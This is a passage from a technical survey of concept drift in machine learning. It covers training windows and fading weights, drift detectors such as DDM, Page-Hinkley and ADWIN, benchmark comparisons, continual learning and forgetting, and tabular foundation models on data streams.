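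### Fixed windows, fading weights and similar examples

Many systems train on a fixed-length window of recent data. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) retrains a loan model every year on the three preceding years, so the model for 2015 learns from loans issued from 2012 to 2014. This is easy to run and explain, but the right length depends on whether the maintainer needs accuracy soon after a drift or later. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares windows of 100 to 2,000 examples in a system that looks for abnormal data. After a drift, the model with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest, but eventually performed better. The final system combines several models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

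Fading weights avoid the abrupt cutoff of a window, where an example counts fully one day and not at all the next. With exponential weights, an example's weight halves with every H new examples. After the boundary jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, the new examples outweigh all the older ones once H of them have arrived. A window that switches equally fast holds 2H examples, but the weighted data are about as informative as 2.9H equally weighted examples, as long as the concept is stable. The drawback is that the old concept keeps some influence after a window would have dropped it.

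Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derived when each scheme is best, assuming that drift consists of many small random changes. If sampling error dominates, it is best to keep all the data and weight it equally. If drift dominates, the best choice is either exponential weights or a strong emphasis on the latest period, depending on how the changes persist from one period to the next. Their method learns the weights from past data. They tested it on forecasts of the volatility of 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012, with weekly updates. It had lower errors than equal weighting or a ten-week window, but did no better than ordinary exponential weights with a well-chosen half-life.

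On the yearbook photographs from Yao and colleagues' study, refitting the last layer of a standard network with learned weights raised accuracy on later years from 80.9% to 84.0%. Some of that gain may come from the refitting itself rather than the weights. The full gain recovers only a small part of the accuracy the network had lost with age.

A maintainer can also select or weight old examples by how closely they resemble current data, regardless of age. Mohri and Muñoz Medina give more weight to periods with a low discrepancy from the present. In simulations, this outperformed both equal weighting and a fixed window of 100, but they supplied the true discrepancies, which a real system would have to estimate. Unlabelled inputs are enough for that estimate only if the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. After real drift, an old example at 0.55 has the same input as a new one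 but the wrong label, so selecting by similar inputs would keep it.

### When old examples are still right

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out in *The Window Dilemma* that moving the start of a window forward can remove examples that are still relevant. Under covariate shift, all the old labels remain correct. Mohri and Muñoz Medina give an example in which the inputs move so far along one feature that the old and new distributions hardly overlap. If the label and the rules depend only on another feature, whose distribution is unchanged, the old data are as useful as new data.

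If the shift does change which cases matter, the maintainer can weight each old example by P_new(x) / P_old(x), so that inputs that have become more common count for more. Suppose 1,000 old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of all new cases fall between 0.50 and 0.52. Only about 20 old examples lie in that range, and together they carry half the total weight. By the measure used above for fading weights, the 1,000 old examples are worth about 78 new ones. They are still useful if new labels are expensive, but Jeong and colleagues note that real datasets often violate the assumption of pure covariate shift.

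Recurring concepts are harder for any window to handle. In the image experiment by Mazzetto and colleagues, the third block had the same mix of animals as the first. A window of 1,024 had dropped the first block before the third began, while keeping all the data mixed the first block with the second. A neural network updated only on recent data can lose an old concept in the same way. One remedy is to keep old models instead of old data. Woźniak, Zyblewski and Ksieniewicz (2021), in *Active Weighted Aging Ensemble for Drifted Data Stream Classification*, combine the votes of classifiers trained at different times and reduce each one's weight as it ages. An old classifier that performs better than average regains some of its weight, which should help when its concept returns.

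Drift may also affect only some inputs. In the boundary example, a maintainer who knew which inputs were affected would delete only the old examples between 0.5 and 0.6. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a more extreme case, where labels keep flipping back and forth in two tiny intervals. The concept changes by Δ at every step, but no earlier version differs from the present one by more than Δ. With Δ = 0.001, the usual formula gives a window on the order of 100 and an error on the order of 10%. Keeping a long enough history, as their adaptive method would, reduces the error to the order of 0.1%.

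Deleting old examples region by region requires labels from each region. Suppose the change affects inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, and a tenth of all inputs fall in that range. A maintainer who labels cases at random then has to label about 300 to get 30 from that range.

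## How can a system tell that drift has happened?

Deleting outdated examples helps only if somebody has noticed that the concept changed. A drift detector is a rule that raises an alarm when recent data differ from earlier data by more than chance would explain. By chance alone, a classifier with a steady error rate of 10% makes 16 or more errors in about one of every 25 batches of 100 examples. Most detectors track the classifier's errors, which requires true labels, while others compare only the inputs.

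### Thresholds on the error rate

The best-known error-based detector is the drift detection method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After i examples, let p_i be the share that the classifier got wrong. The standard deviation of that share is

s_i = √(p_i · (1 − p_i) / i)

If the concept is stable, p_i should fall or level off as the model learns. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, and compares later values with two thresholds:

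warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min

drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

When DDM issues a warning, the system starts saving incoming examples. If the error rate reaches the drift threshold, the system trains a new model on only the saved examples. If the error rate falls back first, the system treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

Suppose a classifier was wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 examples, which puts the warning threshold at 11.9% and the drift threshold at 12.8%. If its error rate then doubles to 20%, the warning comes after about 106 more examples and the drift alarm after about 240, so the new model starts with the roughly 134 examples in between. If the error rate doubles after 10,000 stable examples instead, the alarm takes about 640 examples, because the longer record of good results dilutes the new errors. A later variant called RDDM discards old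 results for this reason.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data whose concept changed every 1,000 examples. On one dataset where all the labels reversed, a neural network ended with an error rate of 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. A simple linear model improved only from 12.6% to 11.5%. They also used DDM to choose the training data for a decision tree on the Electricity dataset. On the final week, this tree had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 23.5% for a tree trained on all earlier data and 24.7% for one trained on the last year. On the final day, the error rates were 10.4%, 18.7% and 12.5%, in the same order, but a day has only 48 records, so the trees made just 5, 9 and 6 errors.

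### Adding up the excess errors

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from quality control in factories. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by Page and later work by Hinkley, which is why researchers on drift usually call it the Page-Hinkley test. The version analysed by Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, updates a running sum S after every example:

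S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p₀ − δ)

Here e_t is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, p₀ is its normal error rate, and δ is a small tolerance. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold λ.

Without drift, each example lowers the sum by δ on average, so it keeps returning to zero. If the error rate jumps by Δe, each example raises the sum by Δe − δ on average, and the expected delay is roughly

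λ / (Δe − δ)

With a threshold of 50, a tolerance of 0.01 and a jump of 0.25, this gives 50 / 0.24, or about 208 examples. For the moving boundary, which raised the error rate by 10 percentage points, the delay would be about 556. If the jump is smaller than δ, the sum has no upward trend and any alarm is due to chance variation in the errors. The formula also assumes a frozen model, since a model that keeps learning may correct itself before the sum reaches λ.

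Minato and colleagues note that the delay grows in proportion to λ, while the expected time to a false alarm grows exponentially. Halving λ therefore halves the delay but makes false alarms much more frequent. In their simulations, a threshold of 8 reliably caught jumps above 0.15, but produced far too many false alarms when the classifier's normal error rate was above zero.

The usual Page-Hinkley formula, as *NOMAD* (2025) gives it, replaces the fixed p₀ with the average x̄_t of all values so far:

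m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ), summed over t = 1 to T

The test raises an alarm when m_T exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than λ. Users don't have to supply a normal error rate, but new errors also raise the average that the test compares them with. If the jump of 0.25 comes after 1,000 stable examples, this effect lengthens the expected delay from 208 examples to about 233. If it comes after 100, the delay is about 1,000. A long history therefore helps Page-Hinkley detect drift sooner, but it slows DDM down. *Metric Hub* (2026) adds that the test tracks only the mean and that a poor choice of δ leads to false alarms or missed changes.

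### Comparing two parts of a window

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, needs no guess about how quickly the data change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed keeping a window of recent results and letting the data determine its length. The detector splits the window into an older part with n₀ examples and a newer part with n₁, at many different points. It raises an alarm if the two error rates differ by more than

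ε = √(ln(4n/α) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁ / n

The parameter α limits the probability of a false alarm. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part of its window, and the window grows again until the next change. The split also shows roughly when the drift occurred.

With α = 0.01 and 1,000 stable examples in the window, a jump of 0.25 takes about 116 new examples to detect, and a jump of 0.10 takes about 2,400. A jump of 0.05 would never exceed the threshold, because m can't be larger than the number of old examples, however many new ones arrive. The number of examples ADWIN needs grows with 1/Δe², compared with 1/Δe for CUSUM, so ADWIN is relatively slow to detect small changes.

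None of these detectors can react before the labels arrive. In *What Changed?*, a detector found real drift after about 1,300 examples, but it took 2,300 or 3,300 when labels came 1,000 or 2,000 examples late. Partial labelling also delays detection. If people label one case in five, it takes about 1,040 cases to collect the 208 labelled ones in the CUSUM example.

### Detectors that need no labels

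Inputs are available immediately, so a detector can compare old inputs with new ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one numerical feature at a time. Let F_old(x) and F_new(x) be the shares of old and new values that are no higher than x. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Khan and Sadaoui give an alarm threshold of √(−ln(α) / n) for two windows of n examples. They describe a detector that applies it to the classifier's errors, but the same comparison works for a feature. If a feature's values were evenly spread from 0 to 1 and half of them now fall between 0.50 and 0.52, the largest gap is about 0.25. With 200 examples per window and α = 0.01, the threshold is 0.15, so the test would very probably catch the change.

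A separate test on each feature misses changes in how features combine. If height and weight used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, each may still have the same distribution as before. Testing many features also produces more false alarms. If 100 unchanged features are each tested at a 1% false-alarm rate, each round gives one false alarm on average.

The discriminative drift detector, D3, tests all the features together. It labels the examples in its window "old" or "new" and trains a second classifier to tell them apart. If the distributions are the same, that classifier's ROC-AUC is about 0.5. D3 raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. The second classifier limits which changes D3 can detect. A linear one would miss the reversed relation between height and weight.

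No method that uses only the inputs can detect a pure change in P(Y|X), such as the moving boundary. The inputs keep the same distribution, and so does anything computed from them, including D and the ROC-AUC of D3's classifier. The probability of an alarm after the drift is therefore the same as the probability of a false alarm before it, even with more inputs or a better test.

In experiments reported in *What Changed?*, a detector of the D3 type found a change in the inputs within 1,000 examples but missed every change in the labelling rule. Label-free detection can still help detect real drift, because in practice the inputs often change at the same time. When they don't, somebody has to label at least some new cases. With labels for 20% of the examples, *CADM* (Hu, Liu and He, 2023) detected 70 of 76 drifts, usually within 200 to 400 examples, and raised no false alarms. However, its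 artificial drifts reversed every label, which is the easiest kind of real drift to detect.

### Which detector works best?

Khan and Sadaoui (2026) compared 15 methods on six artificial streams, each with three drifts, and on two real datasets, Electricity and a collection of network traffic. They scored each method by the ROC-AUC of the classifier it kept up to date, so the results don't show how quickly or how often the method detected drift.

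Eleven of the methods were single detectors that triggered retraining on recent examples. They averaged between 0.58 and 0.69 on sudden drifts and between 0.58 and 0.60 on gradual ones when combined with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. The other four were ensembles, which combine several classifiers and reweight or replace them. The best of these, the adaptive random forest, averaged 0.94 on both kinds of drift.

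The near-tie among single detectors is weak evidence that they detect drift equally well. On four of the six artificial streams, the tree scored between 0.47 and 0.57 with almost all of them, about the same as random guessing. The adaptive forest scored at least 0.96 on those streams, so the task was learnable. The single detectors may have missed the drifts, or the tree may have had too few examples to recover, and ROC-AUC can't distinguish the two. The forest's lead isn't evidence of better detection, because an ensemble also changes the type of classifier. On the network traffic, the forest scored 0.63, while the tree scored 0.77 or 0.78 with most single detectors.

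Measuring how well a method detects drift requires knowing when the drift happened. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, therefore shuffled seven real datasets to remove existing drift, then inserted one change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of drift, and tuned each of 14 detectors on the six datasets it was not being tested on. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent error rates with older ones, did best overall. Page-Hinkley was near the bottom even after tuning. A detector that used only the inputs came first when features swapped places, but close to last when one class took another's label. Most detectors did worse on gradual drifts than on sudden ones. The shuffling also removed seasons and runs of similar examples, which cause many false alarms in practice, so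 false alarm rates are probably higher on unshuffled data.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors on 16 datasets and found no overall winner. ADWIN detected the most drifts and was among the fastest, but raised more false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. Page-Hinkley's overall score was competitive, unlike in the tests by Cerqueira and colleagues. One reason studies disagree is that a detector's results depend on the classifier it monitors. Iovine and colleagues tested detectors on one stream with gradual drift, using a common score that rewards rare false alarms, short delays and few missed drifts. DDM scored 29.6 and came first when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats features as independent, even though it missed 70% of the drifts. When it monitored a Hoeffding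 tree, it scored 1.1 and came last of three.

The choice of detector may also matter less than what the system does after the alarm. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) swapped its own detector for Page-Hinkley in a system that predicts interference in wireless networks. Page-Hinkley reacted later, after 572 samples instead of 462 in one test. It also dated the change less exactly, which lowered coverage by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points when the system used the alarm to decide which old data to discard. When the system kept and regrouped the old data, the difference in coverage was too small to measure.

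### Does perceived drift depend on the window?

Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and argue that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. Their first argument is that a detector compares samples, and the choice of samples partly determines whether drift appears. A shop that compares weekdays with weekends will find a change in its customers twice a week, but if it compares whole weeks, it may find none.

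Their example is a bell-shaped distribution whose mean rises in steps from 0 to about 10 over 100 units of time. To compare the start with the end, someone has to split the window in two. A split near the end represents the latest distribution accurately but mixes together all the earlier ones, and a split near the start does the reverse. Wherever the split falls between steps, the means of the two parts differ by 5, only about half of the true change.

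This shows that a window can distort the apparent size and shape of a drift. The drift in the example is still real, and almost any split would reveal it. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that a detector might well notice it.

Their second argument is harder to answer. Real streams rarely come with a record of when the distribution changed, so nobody can check most alarms. Researchers often cite higher accuracy as evidence that a detector works, but frequent alarms also lead to frequent retraining, which can raise accuracy even if the alarms are random, as on the Electricity data. A maintainer can still label a fresh sample after an alarm and measure whether the model has become less accurate. A drop in accuracy confirms a problem with the model, but not when or why the data changed.

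### Detectors against plain retraining

To test whether detectors help in practice, Gower-Winter and colleagues prequentially evaluated 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 examples each. They combined five detectors (DDM, ADWIN, two versions of D3 and another label-free detector called IBDD) with two simple models, naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree. Each alarm reset the model, which then learned from scratch. For comparison, they ran the same models without detectors, either never resetting them or resetting them at fixed intervals.

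The other main methods compared were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The adaptive random forest learns from every example and uses built-in detectors to replace failing trees. The Mondrian forest also learns from every example but has no detector. Two ordinary forests, also without detectors, were retrained from scratch at fixed intervals, one on all past data and the other on only the most recent interval. The interval was 50 examples for most streams, 500 for the two insect streams and 5,000 for Forest Covertype.

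The online forests could learn from each label immediately, while the ordinary forests had to wait for the next retraining, so Gower-Winter and colleagues reran the online forests on the ordinary forests' schedule. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first column of results shows the highest score from any of the ten pairings of a detector with a simple model.

| Stream | Best detector pair | Adaptive forest | Mondrian forest | Ordinary forest, recent data | Ordinary forest, all data | Adaptive, rerun | Mondrian, rerun |
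|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 86.7 | 88.3 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 76.9 |
| Forest Covertype | 87.0 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Insects, abrupt | 63.7 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Insects, incremental | 52.8 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 56.8 | 55.7 |
| Keystroke | 77.5 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Luxembourg | 90.2 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 91.6 |
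| MIRS | 66.9 | 76.5 | 73.7 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| NOAA weather | 73.0 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| Ozone | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Rialto | 55.8 | 72.8 | 82.8 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 63.3 | 74.7 |
| Yoga | 56.8 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 62.9 | 79.0 | 67.8 | 75.2 |

An online forest that updated immediately beat two ordinary forests, one trained on all past data and one trained on recent data, on seven of the 11 streams. When all three updated on the same schedule, the online forest won on none. The forest trained on all past data won on eight, and the one trained on recent data won on Electricity and the two insect streams. The insect streams were built with deliberate temperature changes, so discarding old data helped where drift was known to exist.

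Part of the online forests' loss in the rerun has little to do with drift. In Forest Covertype, consecutive examples often share a label, so the last-label rule scored 91.4%, better than every forest. A model that waits up to 5,000 examples for an update can't exploit these runs of equal labels, and the adaptive forest's accuracy fell by almost 20 points. The rerun is more relevant if labels arrive in batches, and the original experiment is more relevant if they arrive immediately.

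On nine streams, at least one ordinary forest also beat every detector pair. This is weak evidence against detectors, because it compares forests with much simpler models. The two online forests, adaptive and Mondrian, are more similar to each other, though detectors are not their only difference. With immediate updates, the adaptive forest won on six streams and the Mondrian forest on five, which supports Gower-Winter and colleagues' conclusion that the type of classifier often matters more than drift detection.

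Detectors did help the simple models. On the abrupt insect stream, naive Bayes was right 53.6% of the time on its own, 54.2% with a reset every 60 examples, and 63.7% with the better version of D3. The experiment had no ordinary forest that retrained only after an alarm, so it can't show whether a detector could have matched the scheduled forests with less computation. This matters because the schedule required more than 1,600 retrainings on Rialto alone.

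Gower-Winter and colleagues left almost all methods at their default settings, although Cerqueira and colleagues found that most detectors improve with tuning. The main measure was accuracy, but on Ozone, always predicting the most common class is 92.3% accurate, within a third of a percentage point of the best forest. An appendix reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, and shows a similar overall pattern for the main experiment. On Ozone, however, the last-label rule has the highest kappa.

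### Alarms for people

Gower-Winter and colleagues object to reducing drift detection to a yes-or-no alarm. They want detection methods that identify where in the data a change occurred and what form it took.

That information is most useful to a person. When a CUSUM chart in a factory signals a problem, an engineer looks for the broken part. A classifier may also be failing because a sensor is faulty or a software update has swapped two columns, and the right response is to repair the input. A forest that retrains every 50 examples might adapt to the fault without anyone noticing it. So a detector can be worth running as an alarm even if scheduled retraining gives the highest accuracy. Whether the alarm should also trigger retraining depends on cost.

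Most error-based detectors can't distinguish real drift from a change in the inputs, because either can raise the error rate. *What Changed?* separates them by training two classifiers to tell old examples from new ones. One classifier receives only the inputs and the other also receives the labels. If Z records whether an example is old or new, the information that the data carry about Z has two parts:

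I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

The first term on the right measures change in the inputs. The second measures how much the labels add, and it is zero if P(Y|X) is unchanged. On simulated streams, this method had no false alarms in 40 runs and identified every drift correctly, though it needed 500 to 1,650 examples. DDM with default settings raised an alarm in 80% of runs without drift.

Knowing the type of drift can save a maintainer from collecting labels that barely improve accuracy. On a simulated stream where the labelling rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. On another simulated stream, where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

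If old and new inputs hardly overlap, the data can't show whether P(Y|X) has changed, so the method reports the two periods as incomparable. The maintainer has to leave out features that only ever increase, such as a date or a record number, because they separate any two periods even when nothing else has changed.

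## How can a model learn continually without starting again?

Some classifiers need no drift alarm because they learn a little from every labelled example. These incremental updates keep most of what the model has already learned and usually take much less computation than training a replacement. Their main weakness is that adjusting to new data can make predictions on old data less accurate, and how often this happens depends on the type of model.

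### One step per example

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, a common type, turns the sum into the probability that the label is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of feature values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. When the true label y arrives (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the model takes one gradient step, which is a small move in the direction that reduces its error on that example fastest:

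w ← w + η · (y − p) · x

b ← b + η · (y − p)

The step size η controls how far each update moves the model. In the boundary example, suppose w = 20 and b = −10, so the cut-off is 0.5. After the true boundary moves to 0.6, an input of 0.55 arrives with a negative label. The model gave it a 73% chance of being positive, so with η = 0.1 the weight falls to 19.96, the constant falls to −10.07, and the cut-off moves to 0.505. A positive example at 0.9 would have changed almost nothing, because the model already gives it a 99.97% chance of being positive.

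With η = 1, the same example would move the cut-off to 0.548. This helps if the boundary has moved, but a single mislabelled example would move a correct cut-off just as far. Choosing a step size therefore involves the same compromise as choosing a window length. If a model only estimates how common a label is, with b ← b + η · (y − b), the updates are identical to using exponentially fading weights. With η = 0.01, each example's influence halves after 69 newer ones.

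A linear model can't represent a nonlinear concept, whatever its step size. If the label is positive only between 0.5 and 1.5, any single cut-off will misclassify some values. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) remark in *Adaptive Deep Forest for Online Learning from Drifting Data Streams* that gradient descent and naive Bayes run on streams without modification but usually give unsatisfying results.

### Trees that grow and trees that take over

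A Hoeffding tree can learn more complicated rules. Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten introduced the method in 2000 for streams too large to store. Each leaf, or end point of the tree, counts the labels and feature values of the examples that reach it, and the tree then discards the examples themselves. To decide whether a leaf should split in two, the algorithm computes the information gain of each feature, which is how much a split on it would reduce uncertainty about the label. It splits the leaf when the best feature leads the second best by more than

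ε = √(R² · ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of examples at the leaf, R is the range of the gain (1 for two classes), and δ is the accepted risk that the lead is due to chance. If δ is one in ten million, a lead of 0.1 justifies a split after about 806 examples, and a lead of 0.05 after about 3,220. Two equally good features would never produce a clear lead, so in practice the algorithm splits anyway once ε is small enough.

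On stable data, such a tree ends up close to one trained on all the examples at once, but it handles drift less well. A leaf that has counted 1,000 positives and predicts the most common label needs more than 1,000 negatives before its prediction changes. New splits can only subdivide existing regions, so an outdated split near the root stays in place, as Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*. The Hoeffding adaptive tree therefore runs the ADWIN detector at its nodes. When the errors at a node change, the tree grows an alternative branch and replaces the old one once the new branch is more accurate.

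The adaptive random forest replaces whole trees. Each tree trains on each new example a random number of times, six on average, and chooses each split from a random subset of the features. The trees therefore differ, and a drift may harm some of them less than others. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector, which can signal a warning or a confirmed drift. After a warning, the forest starts a background tree, which learns from new examples but doesn't vote. If the detector then confirms the drift, the background tree replaces the old one.

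If the old tree is deleted and its concept returns, the system has to learn that concept again. A system can avoid this by storing retired models, but it then needs a way to recognise when a concept has returned. Lourenço and colleagues describe a method that checks whether a stored model and the current one make similar predictions over a window of data.

Trees also work poorly on raw images and text, where single pixels or words carry little information. Korycki and Krawczyk stacked adaptive random forests in layers, with each layer receiving the outputs of forests applied to smaller or larger parts of the input. They compared this model with 13 other stream classifiers, and it outperformed the conventional ones, especially on inputs with many features.

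### Voting by recent record

Other ensembles change how much each model's vote counts. In Dynamic Weighted Majority, which Kolter and Maloof introduced in 2003, every member starts with a weight of 1. When a member makes a mistake, the algorithm multiplies its weight by a constant β, often 0.5, and it removes any member whose weight falls below a threshold. With β = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.01, seven mistakes are enough to remove a member, since 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. If the combined vote is wrong, the algorithm adds a new, untrained member. To keep all the weights from shrinking towards zero, it regularly rescales them so that the largest is 1, so a member stays if it does about as well as the best one. In noisy data, the algorithm can wait several examples between weight updates, so that a short run of errors caused by noise doesn't remove a good model.

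Learn++.NSE, which Elwell and Polikar published in 2011, works on batches. It trains a new classifier on each batch and tests all the older ones on the same batch. Leaving aside the averaging over batches, which favours recent results, a classifier with error rate ε gets a voting weight of

ln((1 − ε) / ε)

An error rate of 10% gives a weight of 2.2 and an error rate of 40% gives 0.4, so the better classifier has more than five times the influence. With two classes, an error rate of 50% is no better than guessing and gives a weight of zero. Learn++.NSE keeps such a classifier in the ensemble. If the concept it learned returns, its error rate falls and its weight rises again without retraining. However, the ensemble grows with every batch, so each prediction takes more computation.

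### What neural networks forget

A gradient step on one example also changes the model's output for other inputs. In logistic regression, a step on input x changes the score of another input x′, meaning the sum w·x′ + b, by

η · (y − p) · (x·x′ + 1)

Most weights in a neural network affect many different predictions, so a long run of new examples can overwrite much of what the network had learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In a Hoeffding tree, by contrast, an example changes only the leaf it reaches.

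*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting in software agents that practised four simulated parking tasks in turn, with 500,000 steps on each. When training moved from perpendicular to diagonal parking, their success at perpendicular parking fell sharply. One type of agent stored its latest million samples and trained on them, and it kept the older skill as long as enough old samples remained in the store. These agents learned by trial and error instead of from labels, but retraining on stored samples also works for classifiers.

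Replay reduces forgetting by mixing stored old examples into the new training data. A small share of old examples may be enough. In *Frozen in Time* (2026), a model of physical flows quickly lost accuracy on simulations when its training continued on laboratory measurements. When old simulations made up 1% of the new training data, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) favoured replaying examples from the operating conditions where the model had previously made the most errors. Average accuracy across conditions reached 89.0%, with almost no forgetting.

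Replay preserves old answers even when they are no longer right, so after real drift it has the same drawback as a window that is too long. It is most useful when new kinds of input appear and the old kinds still occur with the same labels.

Factories often face that situation. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. As new configurations went into production, the models had to learn from their data without getting worse on the earlier ones. The machines produced too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. The study compared continual-learning methods, which are designed to limit forgetting, with a broad set of alternatives, including fine-tuning (further training on only the new data), online learning, domain adaptation (which adjusts a model to a new source of data)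 and training a separate model for each configuration.

The continual-learning methods predicted better and lowered maintenance costs, with cost-related indicators more than 40% below those of the alternatives. This is good evidence against training on only the most recent data, but weaker evidence against full retraining for an organisation that can store its whole history, since the study was designed for a company that can't.

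If all the old data are available, starting from the existing network can still save computation. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) trained on the old and new data together, starting from the old weights and using a modified training procedure. On image classification, this reached the same accuracy as training from scratch but used 2.7 times less computation.

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, even if it remembers its old tasks well. This is called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. The network reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. One cause is that some units come to output zero for every input. In common designs, such a unit receives no gradient, so further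 examples can't change it. Dohare and colleagues restored the network's ability to learn by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. Replay doesn't address this problem directly, because it only changes which examples the network sees.

### Changing the examples instead of the weights

A model can also adapt without any change to its weights. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that takes a table of labelled examples, called its context, and a new case, and predicts the case's label in a single pass. Its developers train it once on a very large number of artificial tables. Training TabPFN, an early model of this kind, took 20 hours on eight graphics processors. To keep the model current, a maintainer adds new labelled examples to the context and removes old ones. The weights stay the same, so the model keeps what it learned in training.

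Lourenço and colleagues gave TabPFN a sliding memory of past examples and reported that it beat ensembles of Hoeffding trees on every drifting dataset they tried. In October 2026, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*. They prequentially tested 14 methods and two simple baselines on five real and four artificial streams, with labels available immediately. The table shows some of the results. Each foundation model in it used a plain sliding window as its context.

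| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Time per prediction (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 86.9 | 167 |
| TabICL | 86.0 | 58 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 83.8 | 599 |
| TabPFN | 80.5 | 103 |
| Streaming random patches (tree ensemble) | 80.3 | 8.5 |
| Adaptive random forest | 79.1 | 6.3 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 69.4 | 0.3 |
| Repeating the last label | 41.3 | 0.2 |

TabFM, which Google released in June 2026, was the most accurate on eight of the nine streams. The original TabPFN, which scored 80.4% in the memory system designed by Lourenço and colleagues, was hardly better on average than the best tree ensemble. So the advantage over tree ensembles depends heavily on the model. Size isn't the main reason. TabICL has about as many parameters as TabPFN (28 million against 26 million), and TabFM, with 1.6 billion, gained less than a point over TabICL. Training for drift probably helps. Drift-Resilient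 TabPFN has the same design as TabPFN, but its artificial training tables changed over time.

On the Electricity data, TabFM and TabICL did much better than a baseline that repeats the last label. Their Kappa-Temporal scores were about twice the best ensemble's.

The foundation models also recovered faster from sudden drift. One artificial stream described loan applicants, and the rule for labelling them changed every 7,500 examples. By the second change, the adaptive random forest still hadn't regained even the lowest accuracy level that Verma and colleagues tracked. A tree has to collect enough examples at a leaf before it can split, whereas a foundation model can use a new labelled example in its next prediction. But in a later part of the same stream, where neighbouring labels tended to agree, two of the conventional methods overtook TabFM. On the streams with gradual and incremental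 drift, most methods performed about equally well.

A context is a window, so its length matters in the same way. On weather data, TabICL's accuracy rose from 78.8% with 100 examples to 81.8% with 1,000. On the loan stream, it peaked at 93.8% with 500 examples and fell to 93.5% with 1,000. More elaborate rules for choosing which examples to keep changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points in these tests. They clearly helped only when labels arrived late, and only on a stream of smart-meter readings used to identify households. All methods lost accuracy when labels were late, but TabFM still had the highest average accuracy at every delay.

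The main drawback is that each prediction is slow. TabFM took about 26 times as long as the adaptive random forest, even though it ran on a graphics processor and the forest on an ordinary one. The model processes its whole context again for every prediction, so updating the context less often saves little time. On the smart-meter stream, refreshing it every 1,000 examples instead of every example reduced TabICL's time from 70 to 61 milliseconds, but its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 71.0%. Predicting many cases together saves more time because the model processes the context once for the whole group. When 100 cases shared one context, TabFM needed 16 milliseconds for each, and its accuracy on the same stream fell from 92.6% to 89.6%. Verma and colleagues also trained small models that process each example once and store the result. These models' prediction time stayed almost the same as the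 context grew, but nobody has shown that the large models can work this way.

*StreamTab* (2026) applies the approach to predicting which pairs in a network, such as a customer and a product, will interact next. It summarises each pair's history as a row of numbers and gives a frozen foundation model the most recent rows as context.

A language model can adapt in the same way if its prompt contains recent examples, such as this week's messages labelled "spam" or "legitimate". Lourenço and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is a poor choice for tables of numbers, because a language model reads a value such as 1.23 in several pieces, a long table uses up space in the prompt, and results can change with the column names or a stray character. These objections are much weaker for text, which is what language models are trained on. Label delay limits this method as much as any other, because a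 label can't go into the prompt until it arrives.

### When adaptation hides the drift

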